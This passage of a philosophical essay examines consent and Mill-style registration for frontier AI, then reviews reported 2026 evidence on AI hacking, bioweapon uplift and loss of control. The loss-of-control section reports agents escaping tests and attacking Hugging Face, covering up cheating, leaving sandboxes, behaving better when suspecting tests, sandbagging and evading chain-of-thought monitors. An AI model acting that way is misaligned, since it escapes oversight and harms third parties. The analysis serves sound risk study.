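Häggström describes the same problem for consent in general. If everyone affected by a large engineering project could veto it, technological progress would stop. But if people have no veto, Hansson has argued, it is wrong to call the arrangement informed consent.

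A court could set a reasonable price and make everyone accept it, but anyone who refused would then be paid without consenting. A libertarian who allows this gives up the idea that people may decline to sell what is theirs, and also has to answer Nozick's point about who keeps the gain.

It would be absurd to let one homeowner ground every plane that might fall on his house, but less absurd to let him object to a 3% chance that he and everyone he knows will be killed. This suggests that consent isn't always necessary, and that the strength of a refusal depends on the size of the risk and the reasons for it, as McCarthy's sliding scale implies. Moving somewhere else, which some libertarians say people who are afraid of planes can do, wouldn't protect anyone from a global catastrophe.

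### Could people invoke any externality?

Libertarian critics of apocalypse insurance worry that anyone could restrict their neighbours just by inventing an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders. For example, a preacher could demand payment from gay couples on the grounds that God might punish the whole city for their conduct.

Defenders answer that the couples and the preacher disagree about cause and effect. Someone who drops litter can admit that it hurts wildlife and still refuse to pay, but the couples deny that they are endangering anybody. A court would have to settle that question before the couples owed anything, and the preacher would lose.

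This answer seems right, but it means that critics of AI development, like the preacher, must first establish that their causal claim is well founded. The argument from consent can't replace evidence of a mechanism. At most it shows what developers owe people once there is such evidence.

### Collective consent

Häggström argues that although individual vetoes are impractical, companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent". This would require elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and voters who understand it. He thinks we currently have neither.

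*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a possible narrower rule, a social taboo against letting an autonomous AGI (a system with general rather than narrow abilities) affect people in ways they haven't agreed to in advance. The system could still suggest actions for a human to approve and take responsibility for. Such a rule might work for robots in public places or posts on social media. But it applies to what a system does once it exists, and it helps only if the system obeys it, so it can't replace consent to the risk of building a system that might disobey.

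A vote can't supply the consent of everyone exposed to that risk, for the reasons that applied to the people under the carter's bridge. But it can give them representatives who are entitled to hear the developer's case and reject it. This falls short of giving each person a veto, but it is more say than most people have when a company decides for itself what risk is acceptable. Aaronson may be sensible to accept a 2% risk, but that doesn't commit anyone else to accepting it.

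## The view that dangerous goods should be registered, not banned

A government can guard against a risk without banning the activity that creates it. In *On Liberty*, Mill wanted shops to keep selling arsenic to people who needed it to kill rats, but he also wanted to make it harder for poisoners to escape detection. He proposed keeping a written record of each sale. A similar rule for frontier AI would let people build and use dangerous systems as long as they registered who they were and what they claimed to be doing.

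### Mill on the sale of poisons

Mill thinks the state would be right to ban the manufacture and sale of poison if people only ever bought it to commit murder. But people also want poison for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would obstruct them as much as the murderers. Arsenic had many such uses in Victorian Britain. Bartrip (1992), in *A “Pennurth of Arsenic for Rat Poison”*, describes farmers who dipped their sheep in it, doctors who prescribed it for skin diseases, and manufacturers who coloured wallpaper and children's toys with it.

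Mill allows the warning label but rejects requiring every buyer to have a doctor's certificate, because this would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to obtain, even for a legitimate use such as killing rats on a farm.

Mill accepts a register of poison sales. The law could require the seller to record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, and exactly what he bought and how much. The seller would also have to ask what the poison was for and record the answer. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might require a third person to be present, who could later confirm who had bought the poison. Mill sees no other way to hinder poisoners without significantly infringing other buyers' liberty.

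A doctor can withhold a certificate, whereas a buyer who answers the questions for Mill's register needs nobody's permission.

### Preappointed evidence

Mill took the term "preappointed evidence" from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. It means records that the law requires in advance so that people can later establish what happened. Mill's example is a contract, which the law may refuse to enforce unless the parties signed it in front of witnesses. This takes honest parties a few minutes, but anyone who wants to fake a contract has to forge a signature and find witnesses who will lie.

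A register of poisons may deter a murderer from buying arsenic, though it doesn't stop him, because he knows his name will be on record when his victim dies. A farmer with rats has no such worry, and answering the seller's questions takes him hardly any time. Mill therefore expects the register to be "no material impediment" to honest buyers but a considerable one to anyone who hopes to misuse poison undetected.

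This deterrent works only if somebody notices that the victim died of poison, investigators find the shop, the entry is true, and a court can punish the buyer. Even detecting the poison was uncertain in Mill's time. Chemists had a sensitive test for arsenic from 1836, but Bartrip notes that inexperienced people could get contradictory results from it.

### The Victorian poison laws

Eight years before Mill suggested that the law might require a register, Parliament had introduced one for arsenic. The *Sale of Arsenic Regulation Act 1851* made sellers record the buyer's name, address and occupation, the quantity of arsenic, and its purpose. The buyer and seller both had to sign, and a buyer the seller didn't know needed a witness who knew them both. The Act's specimen entry shows a farm labourer, John Thomas, buying 5 lb of arsenic to steep wheat. Anyone who broke the rules, including a buyer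 who lied about his purpose, faced a fine of up to £20. In Ireland, the *Apothecaries' Hall Act, 1791* had already made people who bought less than a pound of arsenic sign a book.

Mill doesn't mention that the 1851 Act also required sellers to mix arsenic with soot or indigo, which would make it easier to notice in food. A buyer could buy uncoloured arsenic if he said that the colouring would make it useless for his purpose and that he didn't need it for farming, but then he had to buy at least ten pounds of it.

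Mill disliked the bill at the time. In a May 1851 letter to the Home Secretary (*The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XIV*), he attacked a clause that would have stopped women from buying arsenic in small quantities. He wrote that even if the restrictions applied equally to men and women, they would treat everybody except the government and its agents "as children". Parliament dropped the clause about women but passed the Act with the register and the witness, which Mill later defended in *On Liberty* (1859). He seems to have changed his mind about these, though the book doesn't explain why.

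The Act worked badly. A druggist in Accrington had to pay £5 for selling uncoloured arsenic to a minor, but we can't tell how many sellers obeyed the law. About twelve years after it came in, the toxicologist Alfred Taylor investigated for the government and called it "a dead letter, so far as the public safety is concerned". He found that grocers and village shopkeepers were still selling white arsenic to anyone who gave a flimsy excuse. Bartrip blames the Act's narrow terms and its lack of effective enforcement provisions.

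Parliament tried again with the *Pharmacy Act 1868*, which required pharmacists to pass an examination and register, and let only them sell certain poisons. This gave their professional body, the Pharmaceutical Society, a commercial reason to prosecute anyone else who sold those poisons. The Act restricted who could sell poison but not who could buy it, so it is closer to the drink-seller's licence, which Mill accepted, than to the doctor's certificate, which he rejected.

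### What a register for frontier AI could cover

No single product plays the part of arsenic in AI, but several suppliers could keep a book.

| What the buyer gets | Who could keep the register | What an entry might record | How a dishonest buyer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | The manufacturer or dealer | The buyer, the number of chips and where they will go | Buy through a front company |
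| Rented computing power | The cloud provider | The customer, its owners, the amount of computation and its purpose | Split the work between several providers |
| Synthetic DNA | The company that makes it to order | The customer, the sequence and its purpose | Find a supplier that doesn't check |
| A model's dangerous capabilities | The developer that runs the model | The user, their employer and the help they need | Borrow somebody else's account |
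| Open weights | The website that publishes them | The person who downloads them | Get a copy from somebody else |

Synthetic DNA is the closest parallel to arsenic. A terrorist who gets a model's advice on making a pathogen still needs physical materials, and a company that makes DNA to order could check each order against the sequences of known pathogens. Few people have an honest use for the DNA of a deadly virus, and those who do probably work in a laboratory that can vouch for them, much as Mill's witness would. But if the company can also refuse orders, the check becomes more like a certificate than a register.

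A rule like the one about coloured arsenic could govern access to dangerous capabilities. A developer could sell the public a model that refuses to help break into computer networks, and sell a version without those refusals to security firms that identify themselves and explain why they need it. Most Victorians had little use for ten pounds of white arsenic, and most people today have little use for the unrestricted model, so they would lose very little under such a rule.

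### "Know your customer" rules for computing power

The most detailed proposals concern rented computing power. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended that cloud companies check their largest AI customers as banks check people who open accounts. A provider would identify the customer, its directors and its ultimate owners, ask in general terms what the computing power was for, and record whether it agreed to supply the customer. It would also tell the government about customers who matched a "high-risk" profile.

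The checks would apply only above a threshold, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, then a leading model. Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they can work out how much computation a customer has used without looking at the customer's data. They could set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off a customer who reached it without completing the checks.

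However, a stated purpose is hard to verify. Providers often promise not to look at their customers' work, and some have designed their services so that they technically can't. Egan and Heim hope that a provider could learn enough to check the purpose from how many chips a customer uses and how they are connected, since training a model tends to need a different arrangement from running one. This might expose a customer who claimed to be running a chatbot while training a new model, but it wouldn't show what the new model was for.

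Customers could also split a large job into small ones. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and people responded by spreading their money across several days or accounts, which Congress later made a crime. Egan and Heim want cloud companies to share information to spot customers who do the same with computing power, though competition law may hinder this.

The history of the bank rules also resembles that of the Arsenic Act. Regulators didn't enforce the reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. A register of AI customers would presumably need similar enforcement.

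In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule along these lines. It would have made American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training runs (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security presented it as a measure against foreign hackers. The department doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

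The government has since acted for a different purpose. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies, among others, from renting abroad the American chips they can't import. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will provide a large amount of computing power to such companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers must ask foreign data centres about their customers. If a data centre won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

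Those questions resemble the ones Mill wanted shopkeepers to ask, but the rule depends mainly on where the customer has its headquarters, so it isn't the kind of register he defended. It covers a Chinese company that wants to design medicines but not an American who wants to design a pathogen. Its justification has to come from the rivalry between governments, which Mill's discussion of poisons doesn't address.

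### Reporting duties in AI laws

Other laws make developers report on themselves. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53, both in force in December 2026, require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents to the authorities. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 are also registration and reporting laws.

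These duties are weaker than they sound. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the European definition of a "serious incident" covers deaths, serious injuries, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack did no physical damage, so it doesn't fit the definition well. The European Commission reads the duty more broadly, to include serious breaches of cybersecurity, but that reading doesn't bind the courts. OpenAI did report the attack. It apparently didn't report that its agents had flooded a public library of software two months earlier with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

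Under SB 53, a developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft causes death or injury. This is like requiring a chemist to report stolen arsenic only if it poisons someone. The report need include little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California require developers to report stolen weights and escaped models even if no one is hurt, to report near misses, and to keep the evidence for five years. An executive order already requires state officials to recommend a new definition of a reportable incident.

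Even with these amendments, incident reports would differ importantly from Mill's register. The shopkeeper writes his entry before anything has gone wrong, and he usually has no reason to protect the buyer. A developer writes an incident report about its own failure, when it has a strong reason to leave things out, and no witness signs the report. One remedy is to protect people from sanctions if they report their own mistakes, as aviation does. A duty to keep logs from the start would be closer to preappointed evidence, because the developer would create the record before knowing whether it would be embarrassing.

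### What a register can't prevent

A register deters only people who expect to be caught and mind being punished. It might deter a man from poisoning his wife for the insurance money, because he wants to be free to spend it. Someone who plans to die in his own attack won't care that the register has his name, and a government that trains a model for its army has little to fear from another country's courts. The threat of prison won't deter an AI system acting outside its developers' control, unless it cares what happens to them.

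Punishment, like compensation, requires survivors. Mill could assume there would be some, because a poisoner kills a few people and leaves the police and courts intact. Courts would survive a pandemic that killed a tenth of the population, but no sentence would be proportionate to the crime, and the families of the dead would reasonably ask why the law had let the culprit buy the materials.

The scale of the harm affects Mill's case against a ban too. Coroners in England and Wales attributed 185 deaths to arsenic in 1837 and 1838 combined. The figures are incomplete, but even a perfect ban would have saved perhaps a hundred lives a year, and it would have deprived farmers and doctors of a useful product. If one buyer in a million could use a product to kill a million people, each sale would cause one expected death. Such a product would need very valuable uses to justify leaving it on sale,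 even if the seller kept immaculate records.

Registers do almost nothing to prevent accidents. In 1858 a druggist's assistant in Bradford supplied a confectioner with arsenic by mistake, and it went into a batch of peppermints that poisoned about 200 people and killed 20. A better record of arsenic buyers would not have saved any of them, because nobody had meant to buy arsenic. Labelling and colouring the arsenic might have helped.

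This is a serious weakness for frontier AI, because loss of control would probably be an accident. A register is useful against people who lie about what they are doing, but the leading developers operate openly. Suppose one of them tells the registrar that it is training a model more capable than any other and hopes the model will be safe. The entry is complete and truthful, so under a pure register the developer may go ahead.

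Registration also fails for files that can be copied freely. A farmer who uses or sells his arsenic no longer has it, but someone who downloads a model's weights can give copies to a thousand people and keep his own. The register would then list only the original downloader, who would probably be honest. For open weights, recording is useful only before publication, so the register would have to cover the developer's decision to publish.

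American law currently does little about this. In January 2025 the government added a control on advanced model weights that applied only to exports, but it never enforced the control, and the rule of November 2026 removed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### Records as early warning

Someone who favours registration could reply that these objections treat a register only as evidence for a future trial. Nobody reads a shopkeeper's book until someone dies, but an official who reads the entries as they arrive might notice a danger before it causes harm.

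Egan and Heim intend their scheme partly to alert the government to unusually large projects before the models exist. A provider would report a customer who asked for much more computing power than developers typically use for the current leading models. Checking that every customer is a real legal entity might also help with loss of control, since it could stop an AI system from renting computers to run copies of itself. The checks would work by denying access, so they wouldn't depend on the system fearing punishment.

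But a warning is useful only if somebody can act on it. Egan and Heim would let officials order a provider to suspend a customer who broke the scheme's rules, but an honest developer with a dangerous project wouldn't have broken them. Mill lets the authorities stop a person who is evidently preparing to commit a crime, but this doesn't cover a developer who is merely careless. Officials would need a further power to stop projects that are dangerous but honestly described, and a scheme with that power is a licensing system. It may be a good one, but its supporters can't rely on Mill's argument that registration hardly burdens honest people. They would also have to answer his warning about preventive powers.

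Early warning also depends on how many customers the register covers. Suppose one customer in a million is dangerous, and a check catches 99% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Among 10 million customers, it would flag about 10 dangerous people and 100,000 harmless ones. Investigating all of them would be slow and unpleasant, and officials might well stop taking the flags seriously. If the register covered only 200 companies with very large orders, the same check would wrongly flag about two, and an official could telephone them.

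### When registration is itself a burden

Mill's argument that a register hardly affects honest buyers depends on how people used arsenic. They bought it occasionally, for a few mundane purposes, such as killing rats, that they didn't mind disclosing. AI systems are general-purpose, so someone might use one in a single day to check a contract, ask about a lump in her breast and draft a complaint about her employer. A record of her purposes would reveal much of her private life, and she might stop asking some of these questions if she knew that an official could read it.

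Even a register of cloud customers could be intrusive. *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, a summary of the American civil-liberties group CDT's comments on the 2024 proposal, objected that providers would have to demand documents from their American users too, to establish which users were foreign. Providers would keep foreign customers' names, payment details and internet addresses for long periods. In some cases they would also have to give the government information that American privacy law forbids them to disclose without a subpoena or other legal process.

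The cost of registration also matters. Discussing taxes on alcohol, Mill wrote that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" for people who can't afford the higher price. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that complying with rules against financial crime cost American financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022. They expect their scheme to be much cheaper, because it would affect only a few customers of a few rich companies. A large cloud company could easily absorb the cost, but a small competitor might not. Victorian doctors and pharmacists had commercial reasons to campaign for controls on arsenic, and Microsoft's support for customer checks doesn't prove that the checks would be harmless to its rivals.

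Mill proposed his register for articles "adapted to be instruments of crime", which suggests that it shouldn't cover everything criminals use. The description fits arsenic but not writing paper, even though blackmailers use paper. An order for thousands of linked AI chips or a request for a model that will help break into networks is unusual enough to justify some questions, but a request for help with a cover letter isn't. Mill's argument therefore supports registering very large training runs and access to particular dangerous capabilities, but gives little support to registering everyone who uses a chatbot.

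That limit may be hard to keep. Developers are learning to get the same capability from less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss more and more dangerous models. The Institute for Law & AI expects models below SB 53's threshold to surpass today's frontier models soon. Egan and Heim accept that governments may have to lower their threshold for this reason. Each time they do, the register will include more universities, small companies and hobbyists with ordinary purposes, and Mill's claim that honest buyers lose almost nothing will become less true.

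## How definite the evidence of catastrophic risk now is

Mill could assume that arsenic kills people, but the danger of frontier AI is less obvious, so whether it counts as a "definite risk" depends on the evidence. Mill's text best fits a standard that requires a specified mechanism and some evidence that it operates in the case at hand, though a stricter reader would also want a well-founded probability. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament had to argue about models that nobody had built yet. By December 2026, researchers had tested far more capable models, and some models had broken into the computers of real companies.

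An action can pose a definite risk of one harm but not of a larger one. A man who throws bricks off a roof may well kill a passer-by, but he won't destroy the town. Similarly, a test might show that an AI system can steal a company's files without showing that it can kill a million people.

### Cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published the most informative results on hacking. It builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and asks models to break into them. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it.

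A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results for a newer version of the same model. That version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

Both ranges were easy targets because nobody was defending them, the models started with access to the network, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore spent five months building Zero Energy, which has much stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

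| Simulated network | Model | Results published | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
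| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The three models in the last rows are OpenAI's. A typical run by the newest took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

Zero Energy was still easier than a well-run company's network. It had automated protection but no security staff, and AISI had turned off some standard Windows defences because they didn't work well in the simulation. AISI also tested the models without the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. A setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. But a bigger budget or a human helper might have improved the results, which AISI calls "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models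 crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical". A model gets this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

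Outside testers mostly support the rating. Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers thought their results supported the conclusion that both Astra models meet OpenAI's threshold. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "hard" challenges in a test on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" is about getting into computers and leaves open how much harm anyone could do there, so the rating does not by itself show that a model could cause a catastrophe.

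Attacks outside the laboratory have so far been less dramatic. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks after September 2026. It said the attackers exploited old weaknesses, and that AI made their attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper but gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* describes this alongside a November attack on the department that pays British pensions and benefits. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled the November attack, though the investigation was unfinished. Some services went offline, but payments continued and the department found no evidence that the attackers had obtained personal details, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026).

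There is a specified mechanism for serious attacks on companies and public services, and good evidence that it operates. This is enough for the best reading of "definite", though not for someone who wants a probability, because nobody knows how often a model with its safeguards on would help an attacker succeed. The NCSC's deputy technology chief says only that it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves.

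To cause mass death, attackers would have to disable hospitals, power or water over a wide area, and keep them disabled long enough for many people to die before anyone could repair the damage. Cooling Tower is the only one of these ranges that comes close to this kind of attack, and it had no defenders. The mechanism is easy enough to describe, but there is little evidence that a model could carry it out. It is hard even to describe how a cyberattack alone could cause human extinction.

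A natural experiment may soon test these judgements. AISI thinks that open-weight models, whose safeguards people can remove, are four to six months behind the frontier, so the NCSC expects them to match Astra at hacking during 2027. If the damage from cyberattacks hardly rises in the following year, the ranges will have been a poor guide to the danger. If attackers use such a model to cut off a city's water for several weeks, the case for expecting mass deaths will be much stronger. AISI could get some evidence sooner by giving Zero Energy a security team that fights back.

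### Biological weapons

Diseases have killed millions of people, so there is little need to explain how a biological attack could be catastrophic. Evidence is needed on how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could do without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work in biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI. They fixed their analysis plan before they knew which participants had used AI, and independent judges assessed the results. Of the participants with AI, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without.

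This is only partly reassuring. If the two groups were about the same size, these percentages represent four and five people. With so few successes, by a rough calculation, AI might have nearly doubled novices' chance of success, or greatly reduced it, without the trial detecting either effect. The models also date from mid-2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released several generations since.

Anthropic's assessments cover newer models and more skilled users. The company distinguishes CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2 capabilities, which relate to making new ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released in September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

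Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the AI commentator Zvi, quotes Anthropic's description of an exercise in which people had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help. One of the two tasks concerned viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of its 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

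Mythos 5.2 seems to save experts a lot of time, though their plans still probably wouldn't work. Zvi agrees that the model doesn't reach CB-2, but he wants Anthropic to say what result would have changed its mind. His complaint is fair, because a company that decides what the results mean after seeing them can always conclude that its new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one.

There is also some evidence from actual use. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. "Could support" covers a good deal of legitimate research, so this doesn't show that anyone was building a weapon. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for 11 months Anthropic's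 biology filters weren't working on its contractors' conversations with its models. Nobody has reported that a contractor misused this, but the failure is a reason not to assume that a safeguard works because a company says it has one.

The risk of an AI-assisted pandemic therefore has a very clear mechanism. There is moderate evidence that AI helps skilled people and almost none that it helps beginners. The risk meets the best reading of "definite", though less clearly than the risk of cyberattacks does, and no one has a well-founded probability for it. Causing mass death would take considerably more than mastering the laboratory work. A terrorist would also need to make a pathogen that spreads and release it without being caught first, and neither the trial nor Anthropic's exercise tested that. Extinction would take much more still, because the disease would have to reach and kill practically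 everyone.

A larger trial with current models could change this verdict in either direction. It would need a little over 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. If 30% of novices with AI succeeded, the danger would no longer depend on a small number of trained biologists. If they still did no better than novices without it, the case for restricting public access would be weak, although checking on experts might still be justified.

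### Loss of control

The case for calling loss of control a definite risk depends on three claims: that a system would act against its developers, that they wouldn't notice in time, and that it would get the means to do great damage. In 2026 there was evidence for the first, some for the second, and much less for the third.

In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on computers by themselves) attacked Hugging Face in July. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* describes a September essay in which Amodei said the agents had behaved like a highly coordinated collective and attacked targets unrelated to their assignment. Breakthrough Journal adds that they communicated secretly, violated instructions and covered up cheating.

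By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident involving its own models. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were then investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Most of these were presumably much less serious than a break-in.

People disagree about what the incidents mean. Breakthrough Journal sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration" of its tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says it later retreated from this claim. The dispute matters less for Mill's principle than it may seem. A system can be dangerous whatever its goals, and the first step requires only that it does things its developers have forbidden,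 which has now happened several times. Still, a system that breaks into a computer while working on a test is a long way from one that would kill people to achieve its goals.

Newer models seem less likely to try to break out of their test environments. In an OpenAI test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by leaving a deliberately weakened test environment. Mythos 5 left the environment in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

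These are large improvements, if the tests measure what they seem to. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer in tests than it is elsewhere, and Anthropic accepts that this suspicion makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

Developers might also fail to notice in time. They rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Monitors didn't detect Astra deliberately doing badly on tests when OpenAI instructed it to, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks. Because Astra was following instructions, these results show that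 it can hide some things, but not that it is inclined to. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that employees of AI companies have told Axios that some unreleased models show signs of concealing their reasoning, but outsiders can't check this yet.

The argument is weakest on the means to do great damage. An uncontrolled system with Astra's hacking skills could do a lot of harm to computer networks. Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over large parts of the internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be a disaster, but the estimate is of money, not deaths, and nothing disclosed in 2026 involved a system getting hold of a physical means of killing large numbers of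 people.

Nor has any system rapidly improved itself, which some people think could make up for this. AI does speed up the work of building AI, though. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in November that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic go about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. Anthropic had said in September that it saw no sustained doubling. Zvi, who reports METR's estimate, thinks Anthropic should have concluded that Mythos 5.2 crosses its threshold for this danger.

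Anthropic considers the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. Its *Risk Report* (2026) supports this with a chain of eight claims, much like a safety case. Two are that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. METR questioned the method but agreed with the conclusion.

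Anthropic's verdict of "low" doesn't give a probability. Someone might reasonably call a 1% risk low, but a 1% risk of extinction would mean 80 million expected deaths. So the verdict doesn't show that the danger is too small to weigh.

Loss of control has already damaged other people's computers, so the risk of that harm is definite. On the best reading of the evidence, the risk of mass death is not yet definite, though a strict reader who asked for the missing steps now has the first and part of the second. That verdict would change to definite if a system kept running for weeks despite its developers' attempts to stop it, or quietly acquired money and equipment. The risk would look less definite if rates of misbehaviour stayed low through several generations of models in ordinary use, and researchers could check a model's reasoning without relying on the model's own written account of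 it.

### Newer forecasts of catastrophe

None of this evidence gives a probability, so a stricter reader might turn again to expert opinion. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says that the median AI researcher in a survey by the research group AI Impacts sees a roughly 10% chance that AI will kill everyone if people keep building it. Scher is summarizing the survey loosely, and his institute thinks that building superintelligent AI with current methods would end in catastrophe. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and that centralized control of AI is a bigger danger.

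Scher's 10% is higher than the AI experts' 3% in the 2022 tournament, but the two figures come from different people answering different questions, so the increase doesn't show that experts have become more worried. Even if they have, Scher's figure has the same weakness as the older ones, since a survey collects opinions without testing the reasons for them.

Forecasts about the next few years are more useful, because we can soon find out whether they were right. Amodei's warning about a botnet covers the period up to September 2027. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. If neither happens, we should trust these forecasters less when they predict something worse. If both happen, that would be weaker evidence for their worse predictions, because neither forecast is about mass death.

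Forecasts of AI's hacking ability have so far tended to be too low. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, which would make it nearly three times as long after a year. In February it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would make it about six times as long, and the next two models exceeded even this faster trend. AISI's chief executive expected Zero Energy to "hold for a lot longer" than it did. This record is a reason to expect rapid progress in hacking, but it is weak evidence about the probability of extinction, which also depends on what people do with the models and how well they defend themselves.

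### Developers' warnings and pauses

The people who know most about unreleased models work for the companies that build them. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that when Coxon left Anthropic, he said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. This is evidence of what insiders believe, and perhaps of what they have seen, but Coxon offered little that outsiders could check.

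Companies' statements are harder to interpret, because a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. Breakthrough Journal mentions another suspicion, that companies call for a slower pace because they want to spend less on the race. But a company that wants to release a model also has a reason to describe its risks as low. Either kind of statement deserves more trust when it goes against the company's interests or when an outsider has checked it, as AISI did with Astra.

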